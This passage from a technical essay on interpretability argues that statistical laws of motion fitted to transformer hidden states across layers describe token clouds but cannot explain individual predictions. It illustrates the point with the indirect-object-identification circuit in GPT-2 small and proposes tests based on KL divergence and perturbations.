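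*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) also mostly describes shapes, using more than 25,000 token-by-token paths from an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Anderson tested one prediction by training a network to map the first state of a reasoning chain directly to its last. On held-out legal tasks, a trained decoder recovered the right answer from the predicted state 63.6% of the time, ten percentage points above the baselines. This shows that the start of a chain contains information about its end, but does not test a law for the steps between them.

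Anderson also found that successive steps point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.4, and suggested that attention and feed-forward layers work against each other. A simpler explanation is that neighbouring tokens have nearly unrelated final states. If every state were drawn independently from the same distribution, the cosine would be −0.5, because a step toward an unusual position is usually followed by a step back. The rule x(t+1) = 0.2 x(t) + ε(t) gives exactly −0.4.

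Carson and Reisizadeh justify using the sentence as the unit of time by reporting that steps between sentences are orders of magnitude longer than steps between tokens. Under the rule with factor 0.2, however, a step across a whole sentence is only about 12% longer than a step between neighbouring tokens. Even if the representation moved in a straight line, the sentence step could not be longer than all the token steps in the sentence added together. The ratio they report may come from how they normalised or filtered the steps.

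### What carries over to depth

The same weights produce every sentence, so researchers can fit one law to all of a model's transitions between sentences. A law for movement through the layers needs separate parameters for each layer, and each path supplies only one transition per layer to fit them.

Using sentences as time steps helps less than it seems to. In Jaca and colleagues' formulation, the fixed rule acts on the hidden states of the whole context window, not just the newest vector. Because the context grows with every sentence, the best law for the newest vector alone may differ between the second sentence and the fortieth. Some of the hidden regimes may only reflect this change.

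Hidden regimes could still be useful across layers, where a single Gaussian may also fit the errors poorly. In Quemy's 16 components, four affine laws per layer would need 68 coefficients for each predicted coordinate. His quadratic drift needs 153, so he has enough paths to fit the four laws. The transition probabilities between regimes would also have to differ from layer to layer. To avoid hindsight, a test would have to use only earlier layers to infer each token's regime. If tokens rarely changed regime, the regimes would be a coarse version of the fixed component that Quemy proposes for each token.

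## What the statistical description loses about a single prompt

A fitted equation of motion can describe a cloud of tokens well and still contain almost no information about the answer to a particular prompt. Given a few thousand new chunks of *Walden*, the equation of Sarfati and colleagues should predict roughly where the cloud will be a few layers later, how far it will spread in its widest directions, and how large the errors of a linear prediction will be. Sarfati and colleagues recommend the equation as a diagnostic for layers that behave unlike the rest, because it exposed the unusual last layer in three recent models and they see no obvious other way to find such anomalies. But the length of each layer's update, which Lombardo and colleagues measured, also sets the last layers apart and is simpler to use because it needs no fitted equation.

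### Two prompts that end in the same word

Consider two prompts:

- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
- When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

The "John gave" prompt should continue with "Mary", and the "Mary gave" prompt with "John". Both prompts end in "to" at the same position, so their last tokens start from the same vector, like the two copies of "bank" in the first section.

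Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, completes such sentences. Over 100,000 of them, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average lead was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. To find the components responsible, the researchers replaced parts of the computation with the values from a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and measured how far the lead fell. They arrived at a circuit, a small part of the network that does most of the work, made up of 26 attention heads. A head is one of the parallel units of an attention layer. In outline, the circuit works like this for the "John gave" prompt:

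1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the final "to", heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) copy this signal from the second "John".
3. Also at "to", heads in layers 9 and 10 look back at the names. The signal steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the hidden state at "to".

Before layer 7, the circuit adds nothing at the final position that distinguishes the two prompts. Other heads probably leave small differences there, so the two hidden states are close but not identical. A drift that depends only on the current state therefore moves them by nearly equal steps. For a linear drift with matrix A, the steps differ by A times the difference between the states.

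Suppose the name-copying heads push the state by +g toward "Mary" in the "John gave" prompt and by −g, toward "John", in the "Mary gave" prompt. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the best single prediction is no push, and the residuals of the fit, +g and −g, contain all the information about which name is correct. A simulation replaces the residual with a random draw from the same distribution for both prompts, so it would favour "Mary" as often after "Mary gave" as after "John gave". If the noise is isotropic, as in the equation of Sarfati and colleagues, the draw also does not favour the two names in the prompt over any other name.

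Wang and colleagues found that the signal in the state by layer 8 mainly indicates where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser extent which name it was. In "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", that location is the same as in the "John gave" prompt, but the answer is "Alice". Even a more flexible drift, fitted from layer 8 onward, could not compute the answer from the location alone, because the name is still stored at another position in the text. Once attention has copied the name into the state at "to", a good drift can carry it through the remaining layers.

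Wang and colleagues found the circuit in GPT-2 small, while Sarfati and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium. In a preliminary look at the medium model, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names, so the mechanism there may be more complicated.

### Circuits lose prompts too

A circuit is also a simplified description. When everything outside the GPT-2 small circuit is replaced by average values, the circuit keeps 87% of the right name's lead over the wrong one. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit and the full model respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. For some sets of heads, the two leads differed by as much as 3.09 logits, which is nearly the full model's original lead.

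In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this circuit and three others that automatic methods had found for the same task reproduce the model's mistakes. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. The mistakes are rare, 884 in 100,000 prompts, so they barely affect an average score.

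The researchers then added 63 head-position pairs to the circuit of Wang and colleagues. On 26,000 new prompts, this raised the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on the correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Some of the mistakes depended on the object that changed hands. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object word (such as "bone") with what they would have read from "snack", the circuit switched back to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced cases. The movement at "to" therefore depends on the names, their order and sometimes an apparently irrelevant noun, none of which is an input to a law based on the current state at "to".

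Circuits and stochastic equations both describe typical behaviour better than exceptions. But the circuit takes the whole prompt as input and returns a definite name, which one can check for each prompt. A random choice between the two names would match about half of the model's mistakes, more than any of these circuits does under the same test. It would also match only about half of the model's correct answers, so agreement on mistakes is meaningful only alongside agreement on correct answers.

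### Meaning in the deviations

Sarfati and colleagues nearly acknowledge this loss when they locate meaning in a trajectory's "individual variability", possibly in directions perpendicular to the common path. The two store prompts fit this idea well, since they differ by a small deviation that determines the answer.

The equation retains only part of a token's deviation from the common path. The drift carries forward the deviation already in the current state, although the rotate-and-stretch map may move it to the wrong place. The equation treats the deviation that attention adds later as noise. Quemy's simulations suggest a further loss, because his fitted noise seems to contain properties that a token keeps through the whole network.

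An equation whose only input is the current state cannot reduce the noise term to zero, although Sarfati and colleagues expect better equations to keep shrinking it. In the store example, the residuals stay at +g and −g however flexible the drift is, because the two prompts start from almost the same point. Reducing them further requires an equation that takes other token positions as input, and such an equation starts to resemble an attention layer.

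They also propose a hybrid architecture, in which a small system of equations would compute the predictable part of each path, and a neural network, possibly with far fewer weights, would compute the variable part. They did not build it, and it is unclear whether anyone else has.

The hybrid may not save much computation. Most of a typical step in Quemy's data is a shift that all tokens share, and an ordinary layer can produce that shift by adding one fixed vector. Even a full linear map takes only about a twelfth of the multiplications by weights in a GPT-2 medium layer. Most of a layer's computation is in the attention and feed-forward operations that depend on the particular input, and the hybrid's network would still have to do this work. The hybrid would save computation only if removing the average movement made that work easier, and a good fit to the average movement is not evidence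 that it does.

*Latent Flow Transformer* (2025) replaces some layers of Pythia-410M with a learned layer that moves hidden states along a flow. The proposed hybrid would use a small equation for the flow instead of a trained network, but it would need the same kind of evaluation. The paper measures the squared error of the states, the KL divergence between the original and new models' next-token predictions, and perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For comparison, it also skips layer 6, or layers 6 and 7, leaving the state unchanged. Earlier work had found that skipping these layers does little harm, so a replacement for them could look good merely because they matter little.

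### Predicting the next token from a simulated state

Neither Sarfati and colleagues nor Quemy reports next-token predictions computed from the states their equations produce. Sarfati and colleagues compute KL divergences only in their truncation test, which uses real states. Quemy scores only steps and the spread of simulated tokens.

Sarfati and colleagues say that it would be compelling to connect the hidden states to the output distributions. They explain that the final normalisation makes this difficult because it is highly nonlinear. That is an obstacle to deriving a formula, but not to running a test, since the model's own normalisation and output matrix accept any vector. The test would go as follows:

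1. Take the true state of the last token after, say, layer 12, and use the fitted equation to predict its state after layer 24.
2. Compute the next-token distribution from the predicted state with the model's own output step.
3. Measure its KL divergence from the true distribution for the same prompt.
4. Repeat this with a least-squares affine map, with the unchanged state from layer 12, with the average final state, and with the final state of an unrelated prompt.

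If the equation predicted a prompt's final state no better than the average final state does, it would contain nothing useful about that prompt. The published noise law suggests that simulated states would be poor predictions. At layer 24 of GPT-2 medium, it gives each coordinate a variance of 0.64 · exp(0.18 · 24), or about 48. Over 1,024 coordinates, the noise vector has a typical length of about 220, or about 380 if 0.64 is the intercept of the fitted line rather than the multiplier. The published plot of positions extends only to 400 along the first singular direction, where the states lie farthest from the origin. The noise in a simulated state could therefore be about as long as the state itself, and a prediction from one such state would probably reveal little about the prompt.

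Quemy's equation would need more preparation because its simulated end point has only 16 coordinates, so one would have to fill in the other 752 dimensions, perhaps with their averages. His paths are also averages over many contexts, so there is no true distribution from a single prompt to compare with. One could still check whether the simulated end point for "dog" gives "dog" a high probability.

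A test suited to ensembles would average the next-token distributions over all simulated tokens and compare the result with the average over real tokens. An equation could pass this test by predicting common words at the right rates, even if its predictions were wrong for every individual prompt.

Other methods are designed to approximate the model's prediction. In *Jump to Conclusions* (2024), Yom Din and colleagues used least squares to fit linear maps from the hidden state at one layer to the state at a later one, so that a program can skip the layers between. Quemy uses this map as his baseline and describes it as accurate across model sizes. The tuned lens (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) trains an affine map for each layer so that the model's output step, applied to the mapped state, comes close to the final prediction. Lombardo and colleagues' low-rank maps do much the same.

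Because these maps also take only the current state as input, before layer 7 they would give nearly the same prediction for both store prompts, however they were trained. Their advantage is that they are scored with a KL divergence for each prompt, which reveals a failure that is not visible in a plot of two overlapping clouds.

Training a separate map for each layer has its own cost, which Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026), in *SemRF*, point out. If the decoded prediction changes from one layer to the next, the cause may be a change in the map and not in the state. They propose measuring every layer against the same reference vectors, for example those of a few chosen tokens, and they derive limits on the measurement error. Let ε measure how imperfectly the readout recovers the coordinates of the reference vectors. The error in a measured step can then be as large as

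ε · (length of the coordinates before the step + length after it)

plus a term for whatever part of the state the reference vectors do not cover. With ε = 0.05 and coordinate vectors of length 10, the error can reach 1, so it could hide a whole step of length 1. Steps are usually short compared with states, which makes this a demanding condition.

With a fixed frame, one can also follow how much each layer adds to the score of a chosen answer, which Gu and colleagues call the contribution profile. This profile could provide a good test for a law of motion. For the store prompts, one would track the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John". Based on the circuit, this difference should jump in opposite directions for the two prompts at layers 9 and 10, whereas a law based on the current state before the jump would predict nearly the same profile for both.

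### Movement without location

The fitted equations predict movement from location and leave out the context. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) used movement alone to judge whether an answer is right, training a classifier on the steps h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ) of every token at every layer. On new kinds of task, this classifier did better than linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to hidden states. The usual explanation is that subtracting neighbouring layers removes what both contain, including much of the answer's wording, so the classifier cannot rely on phrases that happen to mark right answers in one dataset.

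*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, published in August 2026, found that a classifier based only on a representation's movement through the layers was less accurate than a linear probe on its state at a single middle layer. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on each science question in the ARC-Challenge benchmark with each possible answer, and the classifier picked the answer with the highest score. The movement classifier picked the right answer for 62.2% of the questions, and the linear probe did so for 68.6%.

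That comparison favours the probe more than the study's other results do. When both were trained and tested on the same benchmark, the movement classifier beat the probe on four of six benchmarks. On benchmarks not used for training, its average was higher than the probe's for five of the six training sets.

Adding location to the movement classifier provides stronger evidence. The researchers divided the space of hidden states into 128 learned regions and gave the classifier the region containing the answer's final token. This label raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 62.2% to 73.8%. With a second, finer description of location, the classifier outperformed the movement-only version by 7 to 12 percentage points on unseen benchmarks. Quadrupling the width of the movement-only version did not close the gap.

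A token's starting state and its steps together determine every later state, so this result doesn't prove that movement contains too little information. A trained classifier may have trouble reconstructing the location from dozens of steps. The result is better evidence that the same step can mean different things in different places, which supports making the drift depend on position.

A drift based on the current state can use context that attention has already brought into that state. When the researchers varied only the text before a statement, the same statement fell in different regions of a two-dimensional projection depending on whether the text supported or contradicted it. The drift cannot use context that attention has yet to bring in, such as the name in the store prompts.

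### What would count as an explanation

Sarfati and colleagues could reply that none of this counts against an equation meant for ensembles. They were looking for large-scale properties, not microscopic details, and they compare the network to molecules in a gas or birds in a flock. The law that relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature is accepted even though it cannot locate a single molecule.

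The equation can describe how tokens typically move. An engineer can ignore the positions of individual gas molecules because they are interchangeable, but a language model's output depends on the final position of one particular token. A statistical law could explain why tokens generally spread out with depth, but not why the model answered "Mary".

The comparison also sets a standard that the fitted equations have yet to meet. The gas law predicts what happens to the pressure if someone halves the volume. A comparable test for a token cloud would be to add the same small vector δ to every last-token state after layer 12, run the real layers 13 to 16 with everything else in the prompt unchanged, and see how the cloud moves. Through its rotate-and-stretch map, the equation predicts a shift of

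R(16) Λ R(12)ᵀ δ

for every token. The predicted shift is the same for each prompt and doubles if δ doubles.

A good fit to undisturbed states does not guarantee that this prediction is right. In the earlier example, the layer computes x' = x + 0.1y and all tokens lie on the curve y = x², so the rule x' = x + 0.1x² fits them exactly. If we push a token from x = 2 to x = 3 and leave y at 4, the layer moves it to 3.4, but the rule predicts 3.9. The rule fails because it relies on a correlation between x and y that holds only for undisturbed tokens.

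When Wang and colleagues disabled all the main name-copying heads in a language model at once, other heads took over, and the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. A linear drift fitted to normal prompts would probably miss this compensation and predict that most of the disabled heads' contribution to the output is lost.

Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to find a change to the input that should confuse the model. The model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, so they repeated the other name as well. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but the circuit gave a reason to try them.

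An ensemble law could deserve similar credit without explaining any single prompt. To deserve that credit, it would have to be fitted once on *Walden* and then predict how the cloud changes when the chunks come from a different book, when they are ten times as long, or when someone removes a layer. In one large intervention, Sarfati and colleagues gave layers 13 to 24 random weights, and the tokens stopped advancing. They observed this result but did not derive it from the equation, which has no term for a layer's weights.
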